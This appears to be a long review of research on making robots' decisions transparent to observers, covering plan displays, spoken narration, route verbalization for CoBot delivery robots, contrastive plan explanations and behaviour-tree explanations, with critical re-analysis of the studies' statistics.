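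The 2017 paper gives no effect sizes. In their 2016 workshop report on the video study, Wortham and colleagues give Cohen's d, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, as 0.53, but their means and standard deviations yield 0.86. Both the 0.53 and the value they give for intelligence match the standard error of the difference, so they probably copied the wrong number from their statistics program. The same calculation for the science centre gives 0.92. Both effects are large by the usual conventions, but the samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.5 to 2.6 points in the video study and from 0.7 to 2.6 at the science centre.

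A gain of one and a half points is three-quarters of one fully correct answer. Scores also varied more among people who saw the display, which suggests that it helped some of them understand the robot well but helped others little. Even participants with degrees in science or engineering could badly misunderstand the robot. Wortham and colleagues quote several from the display group. One thought that the R5 was "Trying to create a 3d map of the area" and might then throw something into the bucket. Another wrote that it was "aiming for the black spot in the picture". Such answers seem to be based on what was in the pen and on ideas about what robots generally do.

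### How far the scores can be trusted

Some of the problems are reporting errors. For the science centre study, Wortham and colleagues give the degrees of freedom as 55, which is the number of participants. It should be 53 for a comparison of two groups, the figure they use for a test on emotions in the same paper. The correction barely changes the p-value.

The results table gives a score range of 0 to 6, which is a more serious problem because four answers worth two points each, including the one about stopping, add up to 8. The comparison between the two groups holds either way. But the average of 3.52 is 59 per cent of 6 and only 44 per cent of 8, so the estimate of how well the visitors understood the robot depends on which maximum is right.

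One person marked all the answers, so we don't know whether a second marker would have agreed. The groups were hidden from the marker, who may still have guessed some of them, because words such as "detect human" or "roam" in an answer suggest that its writer had seen the display. The researchers chose the three-point scale because they were looking for a large difference in general understanding. The scale gives one point both to an answer that is nearly right and to one that contains a single correct detail.

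At the science centre, whether people saw the display depended on when they visited, and the groups differed somewhat as a result. Those who saw the robot without the display were older on average (48 against 40), and fewer had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (5 of 28 against 9 of 27). The researchers beside the pen could also see whether the monitor was on, and may have behaved differently towards the robot or the visitors. None of this applies to the video experiment, where the groups were well matched and the robot's behaviour was identical. The display had nearly the same effect there, so age or education probably does not explain the science centre result.

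Neither experiment controlled for attention. A moving diagram next to a robot gives people a reason to look back and forth and wonder how the two are related. A control condition with unrelated graphics on a second screen, or with a diagram whose boxes lit up at random, would have shown how much of the gain came from paying closer attention.

### Whether the labels supplied the answers

The display also contained much of what the participants had to write. A box labelled "Detect Human" lights up while the robot flashes its lights in front of a person. The three questions that counted in the video experiment were what the robot's task is, why its lights flash and what the person is doing. Anyone who reads the label can answer the first two and make a good guess at the third. At the science centre, visitors could watch the robot while they filled in the form, so those in the display group could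 read the labels off the monitor as they wrote.

The display is meant to tell people what the robot is doing, and in practical terms it succeeded. It is unclear whether viewers learned how the robot chooses its actions or only what its designers call them. A viewer could get full marks by copying a label, without understanding the plan well enough to expect Emergency Avoid to interrupt Roam at the next wall.

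The answers give mixed evidence on whether participants simply copied the display's labels. In the video, ABOD3 highlighted Sleep each time the robot stood still with its lights off, yet only one person in the display group explained the long stops correctly. The ambiguous wording accounts for part of that, but "it is sleeping" would have been an easy answer for anyone copying labels. The engineers and scientists who wrote about maps and black spots could also see the drive names. In a later study with a phone display, however, one participant wrote that the R5 was "Roaming detecting objects and movement through sensors", which sounds much like the labels.

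An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving a third group a printed list of the six drive names. If that group scored as high as the one with the live display, the highlighting would have added nothing. The experimenter could also stop the video just before the robot reaches a wall and ask viewers what it will do next, which they could not tell from the names alone.

Mental model accuracy is also a limited measure because it compares an observer's account with the designers' description of the robot. An observer who writes that the R5 reacts to anything warm understands its heat sensor better than one who agrees with the designers that it detects people, but it is unclear which answer would have earned more points.

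### Thinking, intelligence and feeling

In the video experiment, 65 per cent of those who saw the plan display said that the robot was thinking, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not (p = 0.050). Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to lead people to use fewer human terms for the robot. They suggest that most people consider finding one's way around a room easy and were surprised by the number of steps on the screen.

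The evidence for this result is weak. The percentages correspond to 15 of 23 people and 8 of 22, and a chi-squared test, which suits yes-or-no answers better than a t-test, gives a p-value of about 0.053. At the science centre, the difference shrank to 56 against 46 per cent (p = 0.50), and the phone study found no difference. "Thinking" is also vague, so a viewer who sees boxes lighting up may say yes and mean only that the robot is processing something.

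The display had no significant effect on ratings of intelligence in either experiment. Average ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, and the researchers wonder whether people were unsure what "intelligence" means when applied to a machine. The 2017 figures do not support a 2019 summary by Rotsidis and colleagues, which said the group's earlier work had shown "a higher respect for the system's intelligence" among people with the display.

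Participants who watched the video reported hardly any emotions beyond curiosity. Those at the science centre reported significantly more (p = 0.0098). The researchers had predicted this because some visitors to their laboratory had found the R5 creepy and others had found it cute. Of the 27 people who saw the robot with the display, 12 said they were happy and 10 said they were excited. Of the 28 who saw it without the display, 5 said they were happy and 5 said they were excited. The overall effect of the display on emotion was not quite significant (p = 0.062). The researchers suggest that people may enjoy having a robot's behaviour explained to them.

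People's belief that they understood the robot did not match their accuracy. Of those who watched the video without the display, 68 per cent said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but as a group they scored less than a third of the available points. Only half of those who saw the real robot at the science centre without the display said they understood, yet that group's scores were no worse. The display raised the share who said they understood to 89 per cent at the science centre but made little difference among video viewers.

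### The muttering robot

A display needs a screen and someone free to look at it. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) tried speech for situations where a screen is impractical or impossible. Their robot talked about its plan as it ran.

A two-second remark spans 16 of the planner's cycles, each of which may produce several events. The programmer therefore has to decide which events the robot should mention, how to phrase them, how to handle events that occur while it is speaking, and how soon it may repeat a remark.

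Neither the abstract of *The Muttering Robot* nor that of Wortham's thesis sets out the algorithm. Wortham's later book, *Transparency for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, also covers the muttering robot. The following rules are an illustration of how a programmer might solve the problem for the R5:

| Problem | Illustrative rule | Effect at the cardboard box |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Speak when a different drive takes control or an action fails, and ignore "in progress" | One remark for the whole reversing movement instead of seven |
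| Phrasing | Store a short phrase for each drive | Emergency Avoid becomes "Too close, backing away" |
| Overlap | Finish the current remark, then speak about the newest event and discard the rest | The robot does not talk about reversing when it is already turning |
| Repetition | Do not repeat a phrase within ten seconds | Two boxes in quick succession produce one remark |

Each rule leaves something out, so the spoken account is less complete than the log even if every remark is true. The robot would hardly ever mention Moving So Look, because that drive usually has control for one cycle and another event follows before the voice is free. If the head jammed and Moving So Look took every cycle, the robot would mention it only once every ten seconds, and a listener could easily miss a fault that would be obvious on a display. Queuing every remark would make the account more complete, but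 the speech would soon lag behind the movements and explain the wrong ones.

In their initial experiments, Wortham and Rogers found that the muttering significantly improved observers' understanding, to a degree comparable with the visual display. It had no significant effect on their emotions, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive about the robot. The abstract gives no scores or sample sizes, so either effect on understanding could be noticeably larger than the other. The objection about labels also applies to the muttering, perhaps more strongly, because a spoken phrase is harder to overlook than a box on a screen.

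Wortham continued the work in his 2018 thesis and used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to reach larger and more international samples. The display and the voice both significantly improved accuracy there too, but mental model accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any of the experiments. The science centre group's 3.52 out of 6 comes to 59 per cent, so that may be the highest result.

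Speech also made people much more confident that they understood the robot. Observers who watched the talking robot on video were far more likely to report that they understood its behaviour, while the silent display had barely changed this figure in the first video experiment. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. A voice can make a partial account sound complete, and listeners who feel well informed have less reason to check. The important question is whether confidence rose more than accuracy, which an experimenter could answer by comparing the two for each participant.

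### A bee-like cover

Wortham also gave the R5 a simple cover that made it look like a bee, and left its behaviour almost the same. People considered the bee more intelligent and likeable than the bare machine with its exposed wires and circuit boards. They also described it more accurately, perhaps because they looked at it more closely.

However, the transparency measures improved accuracy less for the robot with the bee cover than for the bare robot. Wortham concludes that the cover drew attention away from them. A ceiling on scores could also explain this, because observers who already understand the covered robot better have less left to learn. Measuring where and for how long people look would help to tell these explanations apart.

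The finding is awkward for companies that sell home robots, because these robots often have faces, fur or animal shapes. A display that worked on a bare chassis in a laboratory may work less well on such a robot, so manufacturers would have to test it on the finished product.

### The plan on a phone

At the science centre, the plan appeared on a large monitor that somebody had to bring and set up. Rotsidis and colleagues put it on phones, which most people already carry. Their Android app, ABOD3-AR, uses augmented reality to draw graphics over the phone's live camera picture. The user points the phone at the R5 and draws a yellow rectangle around it. The app then tracks the robot and draws the plan beside it. The robot's server filters out low-level events and sends the rest to the phones, so several people can watch at once.

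Phone screens at the time were rarely larger than 15 centimetres, so the app starts by showing only the top levels of the plan, with a priority number next to each drive. Tapping an element opens the branch below it and hides the others. Roboticists can also display the raw text from the server.

One method for tracking the robot learned from its own errors, but it needed so much memory that the app crashed on older phones. The researchers settled for a simpler method that stores a single description of the target, and ran it on greyscale images at 640 by 480 pixels.

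A longer paper, *Improving Robot Transparency: An Investigation With Mobile Augmented Reality* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), reports a study with 45 people at the University of Bath. Most worked regularly with computers but had no background in science or engineering. The participants watched the R5 in a pen for at least three minutes, about half of them with the app, and then rated the robot on the Godspeed scales, pairs of opposed adjectives that researchers widely use to compare impressions of robots.

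The paper is inconsistent about which group had the app. The description of the method assigns it to Group 1, but the results and discussion treat Group 2 as the app's users. The sample answers also point to Group 2, whose members use the names of drives. If Group 2 had the app, the app's users rated the R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39 out of 5), livelier (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). The other eight ratings in the results table, including intelligence, did not differ significantly. With 11 comparisons, one or two may fall below the 5 per cent threshold by chance. Only the difference in liveliness would remain significant after a strict correction for this, and only if the printed p-value of 0.02 is a misprint for 0.002, as the t-value suggests.

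Liveliness is also the easiest to explain, since the app shows the planner at work even while the robot stands still. Seeming livelier did not necessarily make the robot seem more human. Several people called the R5 "he", all of them in the group without the app.

Of the 20 people who used the app, 17 said they would trust such a robot in their home, compared with 11 of the 20 who did not use it (p = 0.038). The usual correction for small samples raises the p-value to about 0.08. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app may have reassured people that the R5 carried no recording equipment. But one app user wrote that the robot was "Occasionally taking pictures", and so did someone without the app.

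The study's main hypothesis was that the app would give people more accurate mental models of the robot. The researchers asked everyone to describe what the robot was doing, but they did not score the answers and published only a random selection. In the published answers, app users mention detecting humans and avoiding obstacles, while the others mention memory, pictures and random movement. This difference fits the hypothesis, but without scores it cannot show that a phone works as well as a monitor.

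The group planned to repeat the work with Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank Robotics, because they believed a human shape always deceives people to some extent. Bryson's website has since listed a pilot study, *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (2024).

### Pepper talks itself through a table setting

*What robots want?* (Pipitone and Chella, 2021), by researchers in Palermo, describes a Pepper robot that sets a lunch table with a human partner and talks to itself about the task. Pepper's speech is part of how it makes choices, whereas the R5's muttering only reports choices that its planner makes anyway.

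The program runs on ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought with "if–then" rules and a store of facts. When the partner asks for the napkin, a rule produces the question "Where is the napkin?" The robot says it aloud, and a component that acts as an inner ear feeds the sentence back into the program. This triggers a search of the stored facts, which supplies the next sentence. The robot repeats this cycle until no rule produces more speech, then moves its arm.

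The benefit appears when a request conflicts with the rules of etiquette. If the partner asks Pepper to put the napkin on the fork, Pepper says, "The position contravenes the etiquette! It has to stay on the plate!" It then asks whether the partner really wants this and, if so, goes ahead.

Pipitone and Chella compared 30 trials that used inner speech with 30 that did not. In each set, 20 trials contained a conflict, such as a breach of etiquette, a request for an object already on the table or a faulty part.

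| | With inner speech | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials the partner judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time before acting | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Average time spent on a conflict | 47 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

All 60 trials used the same participant. That person judged a trial transparent if they believed the robot's behaviour could be reproduced, and nobody checked this belief against the robot's rules. The figures therefore reflect one person's impression and don't measure how accurate that person's mental model was.

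The higher success rate probably came more from asking the partner questions than from the robot talking to itself. With inner speech switched off, Pepper could not ask about a conflict, so it stopped or broke the rule. The scoring also favoured the talking robot. Putting the napkin on the fork counted as a success only if the partner had confirmed the request, so the silent robot failed when it did this without asking. A fairer comparison would include a robot that asks for confirmation but does not voice the rest of its reasoning.

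Stating a reason may not be enough to make a robot transparent. When the partner asked for a fork that was already on the table, the robot without inner speech said it could not carry out the request and explained why, but the partner still judged the trial not transparent. Perhaps the partner could not tell from the refusal what the robot had considered, or perhaps the partner marked trials down because they had failed.

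With inner speech, a request involving a napkin could take a minute, and even a simple request without any conflict took 29 seconds instead of 5. The R5's planner could not take that long while the robot was driving towards a wall, which is a good reason to use speech to report the plan rather than guide it.

### Short remarks and long ones

To study how much a robot should say, Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, showed 85 people recruited online videos of robots moving and folding clothes. In one video, a cloth comes unfolded and the robot hands it to a person. One group saw the videos with no explanation, another with short explanations such as "Folding the cloth", and a third with detailed ones such as "Taking one end of the cloth to fold". Two other groups got short or detailed explanations only when something unexpected happened.

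The researchers measured understanding with the Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task (HRIVST), which Silvia Rossi and colleagues published as a preprint in July 2023. Participants receive a video's clips out of order and try to arrange them correctly. The first and last clips are worth 2 points each, and the clips in between share another 2. Answers about the robot's intention and what the participant expected it to do are worth up to 2 more, for a maximum of 8. Ordering the clips requires some grasp of how one action leads to the next, so participants cannot score well just by repeating a phrase from the screen.

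| Explanation | Average score out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Short, throughout | 7.19 |
| Detailed, only at unexpected events | 6.73 |
| None | 6.63 |
| Short, only at unexpected events | 5.95 |
| Detailed, throughout | 5.75 |

Short explanations given as the robot acted scored highest, but Nair and colleagues found no statistically significant differences. They report that 58 participants remained after they excluded those who failed the control questions, but their group sizes add up to 59. Only 10 of the remaining participants saw the short explanations throughout. Their tabulated t-tests compare one video with another, so they do not test the effect of the explanations.

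The task was also easy. People who saw no explanation already scored 6.63 out of 8, which left little room for improvement. People given short explanations scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than those given none, and a study would need well over 200 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The low score for detailed explanations throughout is more interesting because it suggests that constant detail may distract people from the action. This is consistent with the decision to show only the R5's drives, but nobody has tested that decision by comparing the six boxes with the full tree.

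## The CoBot service robots and the narration of a route from its log

The R5 and Pepper talked to people who were watching them work, but a delivery robot does most of its work out of sight. When it arrives at an office door, the person inside cannot tell by looking at it which way it came or why it is late. At Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, four mobile robots called CoBots (short for Collaborative Robots) had driven more than 1,000 kilometres through the university's buildings by 2015, carrying printouts and snacks between offices and escorting visitors. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, Rossi and colleagues, 2017) collects several papers on the robots and lists questions they should be able to answer, such as "Which path did you take?" and "Why are you late?"

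The CoBots' logs contained much of this information, but only a programmer could get it out. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) described a program that turns a robot's route into a narration in plain English. They coined the title by analogy with "visualization".

### From a map to a sentence

The program needs a map and a route. The map is M = ⟨P, E⟩, where P is a set of points and E a set of edges. Each point, p = (x, y, b, z), has a position (x, y), a building b and a floor z. Each edge, e = ⟨p₁, p₂, d, t⟩, joins two points a distance d apart and takes time t to travel. The map also contains room numbers, room types such as "kitchen", and lists of the points that belong to each corridor or bridge. A route consists of a start, a finish, the points in between where the robot turns, and the straight edges that connect them.

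The simplest narration lists the distances and turns, as in an example from Rosenthal and colleagues that begins "I went straight for 8.5 meters and turned left". This is accurate, but few people know the distances in their workplace in metres. The program therefore lets the user make three choices, which together form what Rosenthal and colleagues call the verbalization space.

| Choice | What it controls | Settings |
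|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | The vocabulary | 1: coordinates; 2: angles, distances and times; 3: left turns, right turns and straight stretches; 4: rooms, corridors and other landmarks |
| Specificity | The amount of detail | General picture (one statement for the whole stretch); summary (one statement per floor); detailed narrative (every edge) |
| Locality | The part of the route | The whole route; a region, such as one floor; the area around one landmark |

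The program first picks the vocabulary for the chosen level of abstraction and labels the route with names from the map. It then discards the parts of the route that the user did not ask about and divides the rest into segments. In a detailed narrative, it merges neighbouring points with the same label, so a long corridor becomes one segment. It fills in a sentence template for each segment, such as "I reached" followed by the name of the destination, and joins the sentences with "then".

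Suppose a CoBot leaves office 204, drives 20 metres along the 200 corridor in 30 seconds, and takes the lift to the fourth floor. It then drives 25 metres along the 400 corridor in 35 seconds, passing the kitchen, to reach office 412. The route and both narrations are illustrative.

| Setting | Illustrative narration |
|---|---|
| Abstraction level 4, whole route, detailed narrative | I started from office 204, then I went through the 200 corridor, then I took the lift to the fourth floor, then I went through the 400 corridor, then I passed the kitchen, then I reached office 412. |
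| Abstraction level 2, fourth floor, general picture | I travelled 25 metres in 35 seconds on the fourth floor. |

The first version would help someone looking for a letter that fell out of the robot's basket, and the second would help an engineer check the robot's speed.

The templates can themselves introduce errors. To make the text less repetitive, the program chooses at random between verbs that Rosenthal and colleagues treat as synonyms. For rooms, these are "visited" and "passed". Someone who reads that the robot visited the kitchen may reasonably think it went there for a purpose, when it may only have passed by.

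Rosenthal and colleagues tested the program on 24 random routes, half of them on a single floor, using all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words, depending on the other settings, while summaries averaged 14 to 21 and general pictures 10 to 18. Summaries were hardly longer than general pictures because the two are identical on a single-floor route. The settings changed the length and vocabulary of the text, as the program's design more or less guarantees. The test had no readers, so it could not show whether the narrations contained what people wanted to know.

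The test also used planned routes, not records of actual trips. Rosenthal and colleagues did not yet distinguish between the two, and pointed out that the same narration in the future tense would serve as driving directions. But if a CoBot finds the 200 corridor blocked and takes a detour, a program that has only the plan will still write "I went through the 200 corridor", which is not faithful to the trip. Selvaraj's thesis, *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language*, describes a version that also works from log files and live data.

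### Asking for more or less detail

In *Dynamic Generation and Refinement of Robot Verbalization*, Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016) trained a program to infer the narration settings from an ordinary request, since hardly anyone would ask a robot for "abstraction level 4, whole route, detailed narrative". They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine that the robot had just arrived at their office. Each person wrote 12 requests for a particular kind of account. After each one, they read a sample answer and wrote a second request for the opposite kind, such as a briefer one. This produced 2,400 requests.

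The program had to assign each request one of six labels, the high or low end of each of the three choices. The researchers took the correct label from the survey question that prompted the request. Their best classifier, a logistic regression, was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. But the survey questions contained phrases such as "briefly recount" and "near the elevator", which participants could repeat. Requests from people who have not read such a prompt are probably harder to classify.

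A request changes only one of the three settings. In a demonstration, a user asked the robot exactly how it had got there, and it listed the stages of its route with times. When the user asked only about the open area, it narrowed the account to that part. The user then asked it to rephrase this in terms of what it had computed, and it gave coordinates.

The researchers also tried the system with seven people, who first heard an explanation of the three choices. Each person made 12 requests, and the classifier labelled 46 of the 84 correctly (55 per cent). The researchers report that the dialogue produced a correct account in 64 per cent of cases. This figure includes all 46 correctly labelled requests, although the answers to 8 of them did not match what the person expected, plus 8 wrongly labelled requests whose answers did match. The participants said that the answer matched their expectations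 in 40 cases (48 per cent), almost matched in 12 and did not match in 32.

Perera and colleagues do not consider the classifier's errors a serious problem, because users can ask again. That works if the user notices the error, but someone who asks for a full account and receives a summary may assume it is complete.

### Stories from a task history

An account of a service robot's route leaves out its other work, such as looking for things, picking them up and talking to people. The Golem robots at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) run tasks written in the SitLog programming environment. Programmers describe each task as a set of dialogue models and draw on a library of basic behaviours, according to IIMAS-UNAM's *Golem-III* page. A dialogue model consists of situations, each with expectations about what may happen next. If an event meets none of these expectations, the robot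 starts a recovery dialogue to re-establish common ground with the person (Pineda, 2011, slides).

Flores, Meza and colleagues (2018) added a dialogue model for telling stories. After a task, the model converts the sequence of situations and behaviours in the robot's task history into a structured account, from which the robot generates a first-person story about where it went, what it saw and what it did. Programmers can add the model to any other SitLog task. Flores and colleagues tried it on Golem in an experimental task, but they mention no test with listeners in their abstract.

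The main difference from the CoBot method is the source of the story. A map can supply the names of places, while a task history also records what the robot was doing at each one. If Golem went to the kitchen for juice and found none, a route narration would include its arrival in the kitchen. A task history could also show that the robot expected to see juice, did not, and started a recovery dialogue, which is what the person waiting for the juice would want to know. Flores and colleagues do not list failed expectations among the contents of their stories, but the task history would be an obvious place for a SitLog programmer to look for them.

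### Tea or cola

Neither method explains why the robot chose one plan over another. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues address this in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (2025), for a robot that must choose between two complete plans. They extended their group's earlier system, which combines an ontology with a time-stamped memory and an algorithm that generates the text (*Robot explanatory narratives of collaborative and adaptive experiences*, 2023). An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things, such as plans, tasks and costs, and the possible relations between them.

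In one example, a person asks for a drink, and the robot can bring either tea from the microwave or cola from the fridge. A planning program uses a PDDL description to work out a sequence of tasks for each option. The system stores the tasks, their order and three qualities of each plan. Other researchers have put this kind of plan into words for underwater vehicles.

| | Bringing tea | Bringing cola |
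|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 6 | 8 |
| Cost | 27 | 59 |
| Expected duration | 27 seconds | 59 seconds |

The system stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as ⟨bringing tea, has cost, tea cost⟩, together with the period during which it holds. Logical rules then compare the plans one quality at a time, treating the lower number as better, and add the results as new facts, such as "bringing tea is a cheaper plan than bringing cola". A plan counts as better overall only if it is better in every quality, so neither plan does if one is cheaper but slower, or if they tie in any quality. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues offer this rule as an example and expect users to replace it, perhaps with one that gives cost more weight than the number of tasks.

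The rule does not produce an arbitrary winner, but its result can sound better supported than it is. In the drinks example, cost and duration have the same values but count separately, so the tea plan wins on two points out of three. The stored qualities do not reflect which drink the person would prefer. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues recognise that someone may want the plan the robot rates as worse, and they suggest that the explanation could also prompt the person to choose.

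An algorithm called ACXON writes the narration. It collects facts at one of three levels of detail:

1. Direct relations between the plans, such as which is cheaper.
2. The tasks and qualities of each plan, and how these compare.
3. Further facts about those tasks and qualities, such as the actual cost figures.

Each level includes the facts from the levels above it in the list. ACXON then deletes every fact that is true of both plans, along with any facts that depend on it. For example, if both plans begin with the same task, the narration omits that task. The algorithm groups the remaining facts by relation, puts the direct comparisons first and joins contrasting facts with "while". One resulting sentence begins "'bringing cola' has cost 'cola cost', which has a higher value than 'tea cost'". Researchers have since placed language models on top of an ontology to make such sentences more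 natural.

To evaluate ACXON, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues took 30 pairs of plans from three sets of problems used in planning competitions. They compared ACXON's narrations with those of the earlier algorithm, AXON, which had to describe each plan separately. They estimated listening times from word counts, assuming 160 words a minute.

| Level of detail | AXON, both plans | ACXON |
|---|---|---|
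| 1 | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 2 | 171 seconds | 101 seconds |
| 3 | 783 seconds | 259 seconds |

At the third level, ACXON used 91 facts on average, compared with 306 for AXON. This difference is expected, because ACXON deletes shared facts by design and AXON was not built for comparisons. At the first level, ACXON takes longer because it includes how the plans compare, whereas AXON includes only that both are plans. Most of the narrations scored at about college level on a standard readability formula. The study did not test the narrations on listeners or readers, so we don't know whether people would understand the robot's choice any better.

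The table also shows a large gap between nine seconds, which is enough for little more than the verdict, and more than a minute and a half. As a middle course, Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues propose that ACXON retrieve only facts about the plans' qualities, which cuts the drinks example from 15 facts to 7 and drops the list of tasks.

### What a short account leaves out

According to *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018), the CoBots' software modules exchange messages on more than 50 channels at 60 hertz, and the log stores all of them. If every channel carries 60 messages a second, a two-minute trip produces about 360,000 messages, which the CoBot program reduces to a hundred words or fewer. Most listeners will not need omitted details such as the battery voltage, but the program sometimes leaves out what they asked about.

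Suppose the CoBot on its way to office 412 waited outside the lift for four minutes because CoBots have no arms and nobody was there to press the button. The narration "Then I took the lift to the fourth floor" would be true, but it would leave out the wait and the person who eventually helped. Someone who asked why the robot was late and heard only this narration would probably conclude that the route was long or the robot slow. They might ask for a faster robot, when a sign beside the lift asking people to help would do more good.

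Asking for more detail does not solve this, since all 36 combinations of settings describe only the route, which does not include waiting. At abstraction level 2, the narration can include travel times. If these are the robot's actual times, the delay may show up, though without its cause. If they are the expected times from the map, the narration will omit the delay and give a false duration.

Such waits are a normal part of a CoBot's work. During a two-week trial that Veloso and colleagues describe in a 2015 paper, one robot completed 140 tasks, 66 of which involved the lift. The researchers divided the time for each type of task into driving, riding the lift, being blocked by an obstacle, and waiting for someone's help at the start and at the end. A route narration covers only the driving and the lift rides, although the log also records whether the path is blocked and which questions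 the robot has asked people. A programmer therefore leaves this information out by choosing the route as the program's input, before anyone shortens the text.

A contrastive narration has a different limitation because it omits whatever the plans have in common. If the robot has to cross a freshly mopped floor to fetch either drink, ACXON's narration will leave out the floor. This is reasonable if the question is why the robot would fetch tea rather than cola, but the listener may also be deciding whether to send the robot at all. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter explanation may omit something relevant, and suggest longer ones when the robot has no information about the user's preferences. However, few people will listen for 101 seconds to find the sentence they need.

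Perera and Veloso's more practical idea is to give people a way to check the answer. Their program translates a question about time or distance into an operation on the log, such as finding the longest task or adding up the times, with filters for the type of task, the place and the dates. They tested it on 133 questions from 20 people. It started with no stored meanings for people's expressions and asked the user whenever it lacked one. By the end, it made fewer than two errors per seven questions, counting each request for a meaning as an error.

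If someone asks how long the robot's shortest task took, "42 seconds" answers the question, but the person cannot tell whether it is true. A "checkable answer" adds the date and the times at which the robot passed each office. For a total, it adds the number of tasks and the longest, shortest and average times. One published example reports 14 escort tasks that took 2,163 seconds in total, with an average of 145.50 seconds, but 2,163 divided by 14 is 154.5. A reader can catch the swapped digits, whether the program or a typist introduced them, only because the answer includes more than the requested total.

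The same approach would help the person in office 412. If the robot said that the whole trip had taken 365 seconds, including 65 spent driving and 60 riding the lift, the person could see that 240 seconds were unaccounted for and ask what had caused the delay.

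## Behaviour trees and the question why the robot did one thing and not another

ACXON can contrast two errands because a planning program has written out both in full. A robot that runs a behaviour tree has only the tree, and its alternatives are in the branches that its program skipped. The answer to "why not?" therefore depends on how the program moves through the tree.

### One tick of a small tree

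The program starts at the root of the tree many times a second, and programmers call each pass a tick. A node sends the tick to its children or, if it has none, does its own work. It then returns "success", "failure" or, while an action needs more time, "running".

This illustrative tree makes a robot fetch a cup:

- Fetch cup (sequence)
  - Get cup (fallback)
    - Holding cup? (condition)
    - Pick up cup (sequence)
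      - Drive to table (action)
      - Look for cup (action)
      - Grasp cup (action)
    - Ask for help (action)
  - Carry cup to user (action)

Sequences stop at the first failure and fallbacks at the first success, and both also stop at a child that is still running. A sequence succeeds only if all its children succeed, and a fallback fails only if all of its children fail. Suppose the robot has reached the table and the cup is there, but the room is dark. One tick then produces these results:

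| Node | Returns | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Holding cup? | Failure | The fallback tries its next child |
| Drive to table | Success | The robot is already there, so the sequence continues |
| Look for cup | Failure | "Pick up cup" fails, and "Grasp cup" does not run |
| Ask for help | Running | "Get cup" and "Fetch cup" also return running |

Once the robot has the cup, "Holding cup?" succeeds, the fallback stops there, and the root moves on to "Carry cup to user". If the robot drops the cup on the way, the condition fails at the next tick and the robot returns to the table.

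Two other types of control node are common. A parallel node ticks all its children together. A decorator has one child and changes how it runs or what it returns, for example by retrying it up to three times.

### Answers from the position of a node

*Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) presents short algorithms that answer questions by looking up names in the tree. The main example is a wheeled robot with one arm that collects screws, gears and casings for a gearbox. The program tracks the running node and starts most searches there. The last column of the table applies the rules to the cup robot while it is asking for help.

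| Question | Where the program looks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | The running node | I ask for help. |
| Why are you doing this? | The nearest node above it with a different name | I ask for help in order to get cup. |
| What is your subgoal? | The nearest "subtree" node above it | Sorry. I don't have a subgoal. |
| What is your goal? | The root | My overall goal is to fetch cup. |
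| How do you achieve your goal? | The first named nodes below the root | To achieve the goal "fetch cup", I need to do 2 steps. 1. get cup. 2. carry cup to user. |

The cup robot has no subgoal because the designer has not marked one. Han and colleagues sort a tree into a goal, subgoals, steps and actions, and a subgoal exists only where the designer has inserted a subtree node, which only passes on the tick. The designer also has to give the nodes names that fit into a sentence. In the gearbox tree, some sequences have no name and exist only because a retry node can have just one child. The program skips these sequences and the decorators because "in order to retry" would be a poor explanation of why the robot is looking at a table.

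Good answers depend on well-chosen node names. Han and colleagues also applied their algorithms to a simulated taxi, which answered the question why with "I drop off passenger in order to go drop off passenger." The program compares names as text, so it counted the node above as a different one because of the extra "go".

Condition nodes normally return only success or failure, because a check in a computer game takes no time. A physical robot may need a while to work out whether it can reach a screw, so Han and colleagues also let conditions return "running". A user can then ask about a check while it is going on.

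To explain a failure, the program climbs the tree from the running node until it finds a fallback whose first child has failed, then searches below that fallback for the action or condition responsible. While the gearbox robot was pulling back its arm after a failed attempt, it could report, "I could not insert large gear because look at chuck failed." The chuck is the clamp that holds the gear. If a retry node is involved, the answer includes the attempt number.

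On the cup tree, this search identifies the wrong cause. The fallback's first child is "Holding cup?", which fails whenever the robot has yet to pick up the cup. The robot would say that it could not get the cup because "holding cup" failed, when in fact it could not see the cup in the dark. The algorithm suits the gearbox tree because the first child there attempts the task and the second is a remedy if that attempt fails. Behaviour trees do not require that order, and a designer has good reason to put a check first, since it lets the robot skip work it has already done.

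Such explanations also come late, because a node has to fail before the program can report it. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) added nodes that check the robot's assumptions, so that it can warn people before a failure. Participants rated the proactive explanations as more understandable and timely, and trusted the robot more. Han and colleagues had tested their own algorithms only on worked cases, without users, and left open which questions people ask a robot.

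### A causal model of the tree

Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, sort explanation methods by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". Its three steps are seeing a regularity, doing something and predicting the effect, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Marfil and colleagues place Han's method on the middle step. The question "Why did you do this instead of that?" belongs on the top step because its answer is counterfactual, meaning that it describes a case that did not occur.

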